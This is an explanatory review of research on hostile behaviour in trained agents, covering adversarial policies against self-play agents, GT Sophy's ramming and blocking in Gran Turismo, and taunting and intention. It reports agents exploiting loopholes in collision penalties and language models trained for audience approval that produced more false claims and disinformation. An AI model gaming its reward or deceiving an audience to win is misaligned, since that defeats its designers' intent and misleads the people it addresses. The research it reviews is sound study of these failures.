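Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, looked for weaknesses in the agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained. They froze one agent, the victim, and trained a new opponent, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could play unlimited games against the victim but could not inspect the victim's network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victims.

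In the blocking game, the adversary beat the runner 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched. An adversary in the shootout also won while on the ground.

A change in scoring may partly explain why the runner was so unprepared for a blocker that lay down. Bansal and colleagues gave the blocker 1,000 points for stopping the runner if the blocker was still standing at the end, but nothing if it had fallen. Gleave and colleagues counted every failure by the runner as a win for the blocker. The runner's original opponents therefore had less reason to try lying down.

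To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues replaced its information about the blocker's position with a fixed value, as if the blocker had stayed in a typical starting position. The runner could still sense contact with its body, and the blocker could still get in its way. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
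|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent's position, it did worse against an ordinary blocker, but against the adversary it went from losing most games to winning 99 per cent of them. Hiding the adversary's position would not have helped if the adversary had been tripping the runner, so the runner must have been falling because of what it observed.

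Facing an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to make the runner lose in the blocking game, and the same was true in sumo. Gleave and colleagues tested opponents that moved at random and opponents that did not move at all, and both won less than 1 per cent of the time in these two games. The shootout is less clear, because there these opponents won as often as 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

The adversary also caused activity inside the victims' networks that was very unlike the activity a normal opponent caused. But random opponents caused activity that was almost as unusual, and they rarely won, so unusual activity doesn't by itself explain why the victims fell.

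The attack was less successful in other games. A humanoid sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack worked poorly against ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an ant's body gives its opponent fewer numbers to observe, which leaves fewer ways to confuse that opponent. This is plausible, but ants may also be harder to knock over because they have four legs.

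When Gleave and colleagues gave the runner further training against the adversary, the adversary's success rate fell to around 10 per cent. They then trained a new adversary against the improved runner. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner, and won at least as often as the first adversary had before the retraining. The retraining seems to have removed the runner's confusion but left it vulnerable to physical interference.

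The masking experiment is the best evidence in these four papers that an agent gained through its effect on another. It works much like the comparison with a ghost, and the adversary lost its advantage once the runner could no longer see it. It's still unclear whether the first condition of the test is met, since the adversary might also lie down if nobody else were there. Gleave and colleagues also set out to find such a policy, so they showed that agents trained by self-play can be exploited, not that ordinary self-play will produce agents that exploit others in this way.

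The researchers chose games in which one side wins and the other loses. They point out that in driving, even the best policy may be exploitable. A car that always stops for pedestrians can be held up by anyone who steps into the road, but that doesn't mean it should stop less often.

### More recent work

These experiments still influence research. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) cites the apple-gathering paper, and *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on attacking trained policies, cites Gleave and colleagues. These citations don't show that the results were replicated. One of the drones that Pasumarti and colleagues trained in 2025 provides more direct support, because it appeared to block a rival even though blocking earned no reward.

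El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to compete for an audience's approval can increase harmful behaviour that nobody rewarded. This is not self-play, since the models do not learn to respond to an opponent's moves, and the study does not involve driving.

El and Zou used two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, election statements or social media posts. Another language model played 20 audience members and chose the message each member preferred. El and Zou then trained each writing model on the messages most of the audience chose. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

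After training, harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou highlight, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The training also had some effect on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent).

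El and Zou's most dramatic figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, was a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's posts. With the same training, Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

It is also unclear whether dishonesty helped the models win. Qwen's false or misleading sales claims rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent under the simpler training, while its success rate against the original model improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. El and Zou compare the trained models mainly with the same models before training, which leaves open whether training on randomly chosen messages would have had some of the same effect. To apply the test of hostility, they would need to remove the false claims from winning messages and see whether the audience still chose those messages. The study supports the idea that competition can have harmful side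 effects, but it doesn't show that the models learned to win by deceiving the audience.

### How often does hostility appear?

A striking video can show that a behaviour is possible, but not that it is common. Bansal and colleagues note that different training runs often led to somewhat different behaviour, and they describe head-butting and dodging from separate runs. They don't report how many runs produced either. The other papers vary in how much they say about frequency:

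| Experiment | Training runs | Evidence of frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting over apples | No figure | Firing rates in each setting |
| Sumo, racing and blocking | Several, but no figure for each behaviour | Descriptions and video highlights |
| Hide-and-seek | 3 | Movement and locking of objects in each run |
| Trapping seekers | No figure | Similar results with different penalties for approaching the walls |
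| Lying down to win | 5 for each victim | Win rates over 1,000 games for the best of the five adversaries |

The number of runs matters because researchers are more likely to notice and publish something surprising. If a behaviour appears in one training run in ten, a team that trains five agents has a 41 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and a team that trains 20 has an 88 per cent chance. If both teams publish only their best clip, readers can't tell whether it shows a typical agent or a rare one. Three runs are also too few to establish that a behaviour is reliable, because one that appears in half of all runs has a one-in-eight chance of appearing in all three.

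Gleave and colleagues played 1,000 games for each pairing, so they have a good estimate of how often their best adversary beats a given victim. Those games give little evidence of how often training would produce an equally good adversary. Their plots of the median, lowest and highest results of the five runs during training help answer that second question.

The environment can have just as large an effect. Baker and colleagues tried seven versions of hide-and-seek with different amounts of random variation. All six stages appeared in three versions, but only two appeared in three simpler ones. In two of those, the hiders just ran away and carried boxes as shields.

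The same experiments also produced cooperation, which a collection of hostile clips leaves out. Humanoids in Bansal and colleagues' race generally tried to avoid each other. In hide-and-seek, teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Wang, Das and Millard (2023), in *Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems*, added a third agent to a sumo match and trained it to help one side. That side had been losing more often than it won, and the extra agent reversed this. However, the agent received a reward for driving the opponent back, so it may have learned to push hard without learning much about its partner.

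Leibo and colleagues also used the learners from the apple game in a hunting game. Two "wolves" chased prey, and both received a reward if they were close together when one of them caught it. The wolves hunted together more when the reward for a joint capture was higher. Larger networks, which had made agents more aggressive in the apple game, made the wolves more cooperative. In both games, larger networks were better at learning the strategy that required more coordination with the other agent's movements, which was aiming at a rival in the apple game and staying close to a partner in the hunt.

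## How did a racing agent learn to ram and block, and how was it corrected?

Sony AI, Sony's artificial-intelligence research company, trained an agent called GT Sophy to race in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic driving game for the PlayStation 4. GT Sophy has driven only in Gran Turismo games, so its collisions caused no physical damage, but its human opponents objected to being rammed.

Just over a week before GT Sophy's first public race in July 2021, Sony AI tested its latest agents against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agents crashed into opponents to push them aside and blocked excessively when opponents tried to pass. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) recounts feedback that officials would throw such agents out for poor sportsmanship. Sony AI gives no collision counts from this test, so the evidence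 that the agents were hostile rather than clumsy comes from the drivers' reports and from what the reward encouraged.

### Why ramming and blocking paid

GT Sophy made ten decisions a second. After each one, it received a reward for the distance it had covered along the track, minus penalties for leaving the track, hitting a wall and the like. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that, with only these rewards and penalties, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent instead of trying to win. It could cover plenty of distance that way without risking a collision.

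They therefore added a passing reward. For each opponent up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, the agent earned points in proportion to the ground it gained on that car and lost points in proportion to the ground it lost. The penalty encouraged it to defend its position and stopped it from collecting points endlessly by letting a car through and overtaking it again.

Like other relative rewards, this one also gave the agent a reason to slow its opponents down. The weights given by Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7*, show how strong this incentive can be. Their agent, a later one with a racing reward based on GT Sophy's, has a weight of 1 for progress and 3 for gaining on an opponent. With one opponent in range, and leaving out penalties, its reward at each step is:

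own distance + 3 × (own distance − opponent's distance) = 4 × own distance − 3 × opponent's distance

An agent with this reward gains by blocking if the opponent loses more than about 1.3 metres for each metre the agent loses. With seven opponents in range, a single blocked opponent would have to lose more than seven metres per metre, because the reward counts the agent's loss once for each opponent.

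Ramming can bring even more reward. If an opponent that was level with the agent spins and drops 20 metres behind, the agent gains 60 points, as long as it keeps its own speed. The fixed penalty for contact is 6 points. Even if it applies at every step of a half-second collision, the agent loses only 30 points, plus an amount that depends on the difference in speed. The agents that failed the test may have had different reward weights, but they too could gain by slowing their opponents down without a large penalty.

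Given this incentive, the ramming probably meets the third condition of the working test. If the other car had been impossible to push aside, it would have lost no ground when hit, and the agent would have gained nothing from the contact. Nobody reports comparing the agent's behaviour against such a car, however, so some of the collisions may have been misjudgements.

### Three approaches to penalizing contact

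Sony AI had started by penalizing the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. In early tests against Polyphony's drivers, the agent was sometimes too cautious, braking near opponents or giving way when they approached. Human drivers could have learned to exploit this by driving at the agent to make it move.

To show the effect more clearly, Sony AI trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. This was a sensible strategy, since an agent driving alone still earns points for distance and can't hit another car.

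The developers then tried to penalize only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier on labelled examples to identify which car was to blame, but they had too few examples. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, based on the examples they had and on conversations with stewards, the officials who judge incidents in these races. They tried several versions, but each time the agent learned to collide with opponents in ways the rules didn't penalize. Sony AI blames these loopholes for the behaviour in the failed test.

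Neither account describes the loopholes, but they could arise from a simple rule. If the rule blames whichever car hits the other from behind, an agent can swerve into a car alongside it, or brake so sharply that the car behind can't stop, without being blamed. If the developers add a rule against swerving, the agent may learn that a gentler push on a bend still works. It can learn this without understanding the rules, because training on about 20 PlayStations for a week or more exposes it to a huge number of collisions, and it repeats whatever earned a high return.

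In the last week before the race, the developers gave up trying to excuse the agent from blameless collisions. They combined a small penalty for any contact with larger penalties for the worst kinds:

| Penalty | When it applied | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | Whenever the agent touched another car | Small and fixed |
| Rear-end | When the agent collided with a car ahead of it | Proportional to the square of the relative speed |
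| Unsporting collision | On the Sarthe track only: when the agent hit a car from behind or sideswiped it on a straight, or collided on a bend without being hit from behind | Fixed |

The penalties added up, so one bad collision could incur all three. The small one closed the loopholes by penalizing every contact. The rear-end penalty rose quickly with relative speed and was nine times as large at 30 km/h as at 10 km/h. Sarthe needed another penalty because cars there exceed 300 km/h. Wurman and colleagues had tried raising the penalty for any collision on that track, but this made the agent very timid.

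Even the unsporting-collision penalty didn't settle who was to blame. If an opponent sideswiped the agent on a bend, the agent still incurred it.

The any-collision penalty didn't bring back the early timidity. Sony AI attributes this partly to better training opponents and partly to the agent's improved driving around other cars. The agent now had larger neural networks, a better learning algorithm and better information about other cars. One early version measured the distance to other cars along a set of imaginary rays. A car could go undetected between two rays, and the distances didn't directly show whether it was slowing down. The final version received the position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars, which made it easier to drive close to them safely.

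In a snapshot from the October race, GT Sophy was side by side with an opponent on a straight. Its network estimated a high return for continuing straight ahead, even when the developers moved GT Sophy closer to the other car, but a much lower return for turning into that car. As intended, the agent had learned to avoid causing a collision without avoiding the opponent altogether.

It is hard to tell how much the new penalties contributed in that last week, because Sony AI also adjusted other training settings, trained a new batch of agents and selected the best ones. A later experiment provides better evidence. Wurman and colleagues trained some agents without the any-collision penalty and others with no collision penalties at all, then raced them at Sarthe against copies of the October GT Sophy. The agents trained with fewer penalties were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards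 judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

### Why blame is hard to encode

An agent receives a signal from the game when it touches another car, but the signal doesn't show who was at fault. Stewards judge fault by watching the incident. They normally accept a little accidental contact and consider the context, including how the contact affected both cars immediately afterwards. The rules are ambiguous, so similar bumps can lead to different decisions.

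Often neither car in a collision has done anything obviously wrong. Wurman and colleagues give the example of a human who brakes for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. If the agent behind doesn't allow for this, it hits the human's car and gets the penalty, even though the human braked less skilfully. The researchers point out that in chess or Go, a player's weak move can't get the opponent penalized. A rule that always penalizes the following car also gives the driver in front a reason to brake early on purpose.

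The timing of penalties is also a problem. A penalised human driver has to slow to 100 km/h in a designated part of the track, which may be some way ahead. GT Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896 per step, so a reward or penalty 30 seconds away counts for only about 4 per cent of its value. An agent that served its penalties as humans do would therefore have little reason to avoid the collisions that led to them. To influence the agent, the penalty has to come soon after contact, before all the consequences that stewards consider have occurred.

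People who know the game don't always agree about good driving either. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to compare pairs of agents and choose the one that better combined winning with obeying the rules and good sportsmanship. Their choices matched 78.54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The participants were judging speed as well as conduct, so the figure doesn't measure how often people agree about blame. But it suggests that even a large set of labelled collisions would contain contradictory judgements.

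### How training opponents affected sportsmanship

Wurman and colleagues found that ordinary self-play did not prepare an agent well enough to race humans. An agent that races only copies of itself gets used to opponents that brake exactly when it would, but humans are less precise. The team therefore trained GT Sophy against a mixture of the game's built-in drivers and selected agents from earlier experiments.

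To test how much the choice of opponents mattered, Sony AI trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups: the built-in drivers alone, earlier agents prone to causing accidents, and the curated mixture. Teams of four then raced four copies of the October GT Sophy at Sarthe. The developers recorded each team's score, with 19.5 points for a tie. They also recorded its "questionable collisions", a rough count of contacts that might deserve a penalty. Each agent's result was the average of ten seven-lap races.

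| Training opponents | Team score | Conduct in the test races |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in drivers only | Middling | Responsible for many collisions |
| Accident-prone agents | Not very competitive | Tended to avoid opponents |
| Curated mixture | Best of the three | Fewest questionable collisions |

Sony AI attributes the first result to too little variety in how the built-in drivers behaved. An agent that had raced only against them didn't know how to drive near an unfamiliar opponent. Wurman and colleagues describe these agents as too aggressive, but much of the contact may have come from inexperience, which wouldn't count as hostility in the sense used here.

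Training with accident-prone opponents made agents timid because they were penalized for collisions they couldn't prevent. Suppose an overtaking move earns 10 points and a collision deducts 40. If opponents cause a collision in 5 per cent of moves, the agent gains 8 points per attempt on average, but if they cause one in 30 per cent, it loses 2 and does better by staying back. Sony AI compares this to "learned helplessness". It also resembles the hawk-dove game, where giving way is the best response to an opponent that always fights.

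The agents trained with the curated mixture had an advantage in this experiment, because the October GT Sophy had learned from the same mixture and its driving was probably more familiar to them than to the others. The results would be more convincing if the agents had also raced humans or some other new opponent. Still, familiarity alone doesn't explain why one of the remaining two groups collided so often while the other kept its distance.

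### The July and October races

On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo players on three tracks. The humans won by 86 points to 70. The agents received two collision infractions and one warning, and the humans one infraction. These are too few incidents to show that GT Sophy drove more roughly than the humans, but it no longer drove badly enough to be disqualified.

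Before the rematch, Sony AI enlarged the neural networks, improved the training and the mixture of opponents, and made small changes to the rewards. GT Sophy won on 21 October by 104 points to 52, but it still made contact with other cars. At Sarthe, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The changes also didn't stop GT Sophy from blocking, which Wurman and colleagues list among its tactical skills, along with disrupting the slipstream of a following car. Blocking can be hostile by the working test, but racing allows a certain amount of it.

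People had a large part in choosing how the agent behaved in these races. An agent's performance keeps fluctuating after it stops improving overall, so a version saved one day may pass better but collide more than one saved the next. For the October races, Sony AI started with thousands of saved policies and narrowed them down by lap times, collisions and time off the track. A committee reviewed test results and videos, ran a tournament between the remaining candidates, and sent the best ones to race against Polyphony's test drivers, whose opinions influenced the final choice. The public races therefore show how the selected policies drove, and a typical policy trained with the same reward might have driven worse.

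The start at Sarthe was especially difficult. Eight copies of GT Sophy could get through the first corners fairly smoothly, but there was always some bumping when humans were involved. For the first 2,100 metres, Sony AI used a policy chosen because it started well, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The leading GT Sophy car still collided with a human in the first chicane, slid off and fell to last place, but it recovered to win. In a friendly rematch straight afterwards, the agents used the starting policy for the whole race and the results were similar, so the gentler policy doesn't seem to have put them at much of a disadvantage.

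GT Sophy could detect cars behind it as easily as cars in front, while human drivers had to check their mirrors or look around. It didn't deliberately exploit this by attacking from their blind spots, because all of its training opponents had the same full view and it had no chance to learn the tactic.

### Contact in later Gran Turismo agents

GT Sophy now races ordinary players in Gran Turismo 7. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that version 2.1 also lets them include it in some custom races. The later reward for GT Sophy that Ma and colleagues describe still includes a constant penalty for any contact. It also includes a second penalty, which applies when the agent is judged to be at fault and grows with the square of the relative speed. The developers have returned to judging blame, but the agent now receives a penalty for a collision even if that judgement wrongly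 clears it.

Ma and colleagues had language models write new reward functions for the game. All 200 of the functions they analysed discouraged collisions in some way, but this didn't guarantee clean driving. To test the agents, the researchers limited time in contact with other cars and time off the track, based on the worst results from five GT Sophy agents. All ten final agents stayed within the limits when a person commented on the agents between rounds of reward writing, but only three of ten did when a language model provided the comments.

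Researchers can also make an agent rough on purpose by changing the reward weights. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, learned weights from examples of aggressive and timid driving, then raced the resulting agents from last place against 19 built-in drivers. For the aggressive style, their method reduced the collision weight from 0.5 to almost zero and raised the overtaking weight from 0.5 to 2.7. The aggressive agents had significantly more collisions than those with the default reward and left the track more often, but they didn't finish in significantly better positions. Muslimani and colleagues point out that heavy contact can make a car spin and running off the track slows it.

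That result shows that a rough driver is not necessarily hostile, since an agent that collides more without gaining from it does not meet the third condition of the test. However, the researchers selected the saved policies that best displayed each style, for example those with the most collisions. Policies selected for winning might have gained more from contact.

Lee and colleagues' agent is closer than GT Sophy to something that could drive a physical car. GT Sophy relies on exact positions supplied by the game, whereas this agent uses a small forward-facing camera image and measurements of its own car's motion, so it has to remember opponents that have gone out of view. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier camera-based agent, but it only drove alone on the track and had no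 opponents to hit.

Lee and colleagues changed the treatment of contact only a little. They kept a fixed penalty for touching another car and added one that grows with the square of the speed difference. GT Sophy's original speed-based penalty applied only when the agent hit a car ahead, but the new one applies to collisions with other cars generally, so the reward does not depend on which car was at fault.

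Starting last against 19 built-in drivers, the agent generally beat them by a larger margin than a human champion did. But at Sarthe it spent more time in contact with other cars than either the champion or GT Sophy. Lee and colleagues suggest that unpredictable traffic at the first corner caused this contact, and that GT Sophy had less because it had access to the other cars' exact positions. The agent had also trained only against built-in drivers, which had left Sony AI's earlier agents prone to colliding with other opponents. Lee and colleagues leave races against top human drivers to future work.

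## Can a trained agent taunt?

Ramming works whether or not the other driver sees it coming, but a taunt works only on someone who notices it. A taunt is an act directed at another and intended to provoke a reaction, so it needs four things:

- a target, meaning a particular person or agent at whom the act is directed
- an act that the target can perceive
- a reaction that the act is likely to bring about
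- the aim of provoking that reaction

Someone watching a race can usually check the first three, but the aim is harder to establish.

This definition is broader than everyday usage. It includes a footballer's feint, and it doesn't require the contempt that people usually hear in a taunt. It doesn't require hostility either, since friends can tease each other harmlessly. *Just kidding* (Eckert, Winkler and Cartmill, 2020) places teasing on the border between aggression and play. An agent can also be hostile without taunting, like the hide-and-seek agents that walled in their opponents and needed no reaction from them.

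### Recognizing teasing without speech

Researchers can't ask apes what they meant, so they have had to define teasing by what an observer can see. For *Spontaneous playful teasing in four great ape species* (2024), Laumer, Winkler and colleagues watched 75 hours of video of chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans in zoos. Of 504 interactions that looked playful, harassing or provocative, they identified 142 as clear cases of teasing. The teasers typically poked, hit or got in the way of another ape, and a few held out an object and then pulled it back.

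The table lists some of the signs they looked for, with a possible counterpart for a racing car.

| Sign in apes | Share of the 142 events | Possible counterpart in a racing policy |
|---|---|---|
| One ape does nearly all the acting at the start | 92% | One car acts while the other is just driving |
| The teaser looks at the target's face | 87% | The car's next move depends on how the rival responds |
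| The teaser repeats the act | 84% | The car repeats the act |
| The teaser varies or intensifies the act after little or no response | 62% | The car slows more sharply or tries something else |
| The teaser starts by surprise | 22% | The car acts when the rival has little warning |

Most of the 142 events qualified because they met at least three of the criteria. The percentages therefore describe what Laumer and colleagues counted as teasing, and don't prove that the apes were trying to provoke anyone. The researchers say they can't be certain of this in every case.

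Some of these signs are weaker evidence in a machine. An ape chooses to look at another's face, whereas the racing drones' network receives the rival's position at every step. Repetition is also weak evidence, because a policy without memory does the same thing whenever the situation looks the same. A car that brakes three times in front of an unresponsive rival may just have been in the same situation three times. It would be stronger evidence if the car braked harder each time and stopped as soon as the rival reacted.

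Laumer and colleagues also excluded acts that achieved their result mechanically or brought an immediate benefit. They counted stealing as teasing only if the thief lost interest in the object straight away. This makes sense for apes because it rules out the simpler explanation that the thief wanted the object. But a policy trained by reward mostly learns behavior that increases its reward, so the same rule would exclude nearly every taunt that training could produce. We need a way to identify a machine's provocation even when the machine benefits from it.

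### When is a reaction intended?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention without referring to feelings. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good if it guaranteed that outcome. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

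Suppose car A leads car B towards a bend. If A holds its speed, B follows on the normal line and A expects 10 points. If A slows, it loses 2 points, but B dives for the inside, enters the bend too fast and runs wide. Slowing may also save A's tyres for later. The table shows A's expected points in three versions of the race.

| | B's error is worth 5, tyres 0 | B's error is worth 1, tyres 4 | B's error is worth 5, tyres 4 |
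|---|---|---|---|
| A slows | 13 | 13 | 17 |
| A holds its speed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A holds its speed, with B's error guaranteed | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| A holds its speed, with the tyre saving guaranteed | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| A holds its speed, with both guaranteed | 15 | 15 | 19 |

In all three versions, A slows and B runs wide, so a spectator would see the same thing. In the first, A would do better to hold its speed if B were going to run wide anyway, so A intends B's error. In the second, A would slow even if B were going to run wide anyway, because slowing gives it 13 rather than 11. Saving the tyres is enough to explain why it slows, and B's error is a side effect that also benefits A.

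In the third version, it takes both benefits together to make holding speed as good as slowing. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that removes the reason for the action. Here that set contains both benefits, so A intends both. The working test for hostility would miss this case, because A gains 2 points from slowing even if B loses nothing.

Ward and colleagues built on a similar definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). That definition first identifies what the agent is trying to affect, using much the same comparison, and then counts the best result the agent thinks possible as the intended one.

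The second step gives the wrong result if B occasionally spins on a patch of oil, whatever A does. A spin is the best outcome for A, so the earlier definition implies that A intends the spin, not the bad line it is actually trying to cause. Ward and colleagues avoid this by counting only outcomes that the agent's action causes. On their account, A intends the bad line on laps where slowing produces it, but not on laps where B would have run wide anyway.

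Both accounts depend on how finely we describe what happened. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a version of the trolley problem in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one person stops it before it reaches five others. Whoever diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death if the model treats them as separate events, and intends both if it treats them as one.

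The same issue arises if B has a human driver. If A's slowing annoys the driver and the annoyance makes them dive for the inside, A intends the annoyance as a means. If the driver dives because they see a gap, and gets annoyed only after running wide, the annoyance is a side effect. Most people would call the first a taunt and the second a feint. A model that records only where the cars went can't be used to distinguish them.

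### Testing a policy whose beliefs are unknown

These definitions depend on the agent's beliefs about cause and effect, which are hard to read from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does.

They apply this test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right of the level. An agent trained on it appeared to be seeking the coin, but when researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent continued to the end of the level. By this test, it had never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course to collect them.

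For the racing car, the experimenter could put B on the bad line before A starts to slow. If A then holds its speed, that is evidence that it had been slowing to cause the error. If A still slows, the result is less clear, because A may never have met a rival that ran wide unprompted. The experimenter could then train A further against such rivals and repeat the test, which would show what the reward encourages rather than what this particular policy responds to.

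The ghost car used to test for hostility removes B's reaction, whereas this test supplies it without the car having to slow down. A car that slows only to lure B should learn to stop slowing in either case.

### Four explanations for an apparent taunt

An agent may provoke its rival because the provocation causes errors. Baiting, which also comes up in research on small physical cars, would work this way. The most direct test is to let the agent keep learning against a rival that can't react to the suspected provocation, either a recording or a live policy that can't observe it. If the behaviour continues even though it loses the agent points, the rival's errors were not the reason for it. An experimenter should also compare the rival's errors after the act with its errors at similar moments without it, since any driver makes more mistakes with another car close by.

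A second possibility is that the behaviour doesn't reduce the agent's reward because the outcome is already settled. An agent that receives 1 point for winning, however long it takes, gains nothing by finishing quickly. Go programs trained only to win often give away points when they are ahead, and physical racing drones slow down once their rival has crashed.

Chess players have accused Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained by self-play, of "trolling" its opponents by prolonging games it has already won. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a discussion on a chess-programming forum, one contributor points out that an engine that doesn't need the shortest win can choose any winning line. Another adds that a version of another engine, Komodo, does the same, and that its developers blamed the search method and the engine's use of tables of solved endgames.

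Changing the payoff would test this explanation. A contributor to another discussion, *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, imagines a scoring system that gives 1 point for a win in 100 moves, 1.1 for a win in 90 and 1.2 for a win in 80, and argues that Leela would then learn to finish sooner. Nobody in the discussion reports trying it. Discounting should have a similar effect, since it makes a later win worth less. If an agent kept toying with beaten opponents even when delay reduced its reward, idleness would no longer explain the behavior.

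Haque and colleagues (2021) describe an extra output that Leela's developers later added to the engine to predict how many moves remain. Their account of how its networks learn also helps to rule out a third explanation, that the agent copied the behaviour from people. One family of networks learns by self-play and the other learns from the first family's games, so neither had human games to imitate.

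Copying is more plausible when a policy starts by learning from recordings of human matches, as the original AlphaGo did. If players in those recordings circle a beaten opponent, the policy may learn to circle too, whether or not it helps it win. Later training by reward would tend to remove the habit if it reduced the reward, but could leave it if it didn't. To test for copying, researchers could compare an agent trained on the full recordings with one trained from scratch and one trained on recordings with the taunts cut out, keeping the reward the same. If only the agent that saw taunts goes on to produce them, it copied them.

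The remaining explanation is that the observer reads the taunt into the behaviour. In 2016, AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol after playing some very weak moves. The Go developer Anders Kierulf described this as "petulance" (Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*), but then gave a less emotional explanation, which was that AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning and ignored the margin. Once that chance fell, it made threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost points or future opportunities. A program in a losing position may choose such a threat because it wins if the opponent overlooks it, and an observer can mistake this for bad temper.

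An experimenter could test whether observers are reading taunts into an agent's driving by showing volunteers two sets of simulator clips. Half would show the suspected taunt, and half would show the same policy driving alone, with a rival added to the picture afterwards. If the volunteers saw as much taunting in the edited clips, they would be reading it into the driving. Laumer and colleagues found substantial agreement between observers about which ape interactions to include, but agreement is not enough, because two people can misread an interaction in the same way.

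These explanations can also apply one after another. An agent could copy a harmless gesture from people, keep it because it didn't lower the agent's reward, and then use it more often after meeting a rival that made mistakes when it saw the gesture.

### Has any agent learned to taunt?

A brief search of research papers found no documented case of an agent that learned to taunt from reward alone, in a game or on a robot. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists studies of emergent behaviour, including the apple-gathering and wrestling experiments and one in which two agents learned to play Pong, cooperating or competing depending on the reward. These examples show cooperation or competition, and taunting would go beyond either. But a short search is weak evidence, since researchers may describe the same conduct as baiting, feinting or deception.

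The best candidate is probably the adversary that Gleave and colleagues trained to lie on the ground until its opponent fell over. It had a target, and it worked through what the victim perceived, since hiding the adversary's position from the victim removed the advantage. The reaction also appears to be intended, because the adversary would win just as often standing up if the victim were certain to fall anyway. On the broad definition, this arguably counts as a taunt, though few people would use the word for it.

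Bansal and colleagues' penalty kicker moved from side to side, which is closer to a trick human players use. But they didn't report testing whether it would stop doing this if the defender couldn't react, so the movement might have been a feint or just an awkward way of lining up a shot.

### A robot with scripted taunts

Engineers can easily make a robot taunt people if they write its remarks themselves. Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019), in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, tested the effect of such remarks at Carnegie Mellon University. Forty people played a game against Pepper, a humanoid robot. In each of 35 rounds, the player chose one of eight gates to attack after seeing each gate's possible reward, possible penalty and chance of being guarded.

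The robot Pepper praised half of the players and disparaged the other half, with remarks such as "I have to say you are a terrible player". A language program had generated the remarks in advance, so they did not depend on how well anyone was playing. The players couldn't check them, because they saw their results only at the end. Pepper used the same optimal strategy with both groups.

Roth and colleagues measured how consistently people chose the better gates, on a scale where zero means choosing at random and higher values mean playing more rationally. Players who heard discouraging remarks scored 0.51, and those who heard encouraging ones scored 0.58. The researchers conclude that discouragement made people play less rationally, but other results make this look fragile. Sixteen of the 20 discouraged players beat the robot, compared with 15 of the 20 encouraged players. Among participants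 who later played a second session, the discouraged players had scored higher in their first session than the encouraged ones (0.39 versus 0.23).

The effect on people's feelings was clearer. Discouraged players enjoyed the activity less and were less happy afterwards. One said the robot "kept making me doubt myself".

The experiment measures how taunts affect people and gives no evidence that the robot intended anything. Pepper would have made the same scripted remarks even if a player had been certain to choose badly, so by Ward and colleagues' test it did not intend the bad choices. Any intention belonged to the people who designed the experiment. Even so, 12 of the 40 players thought that one of Pepper's goals was to distract them, including four who had heard only encouragement. This shows how readily people attribute a purpose to a machine that talks during a contest. At least one participant,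 however, said that they couldn't blame the robot for its programming.

### Should we call it intention?

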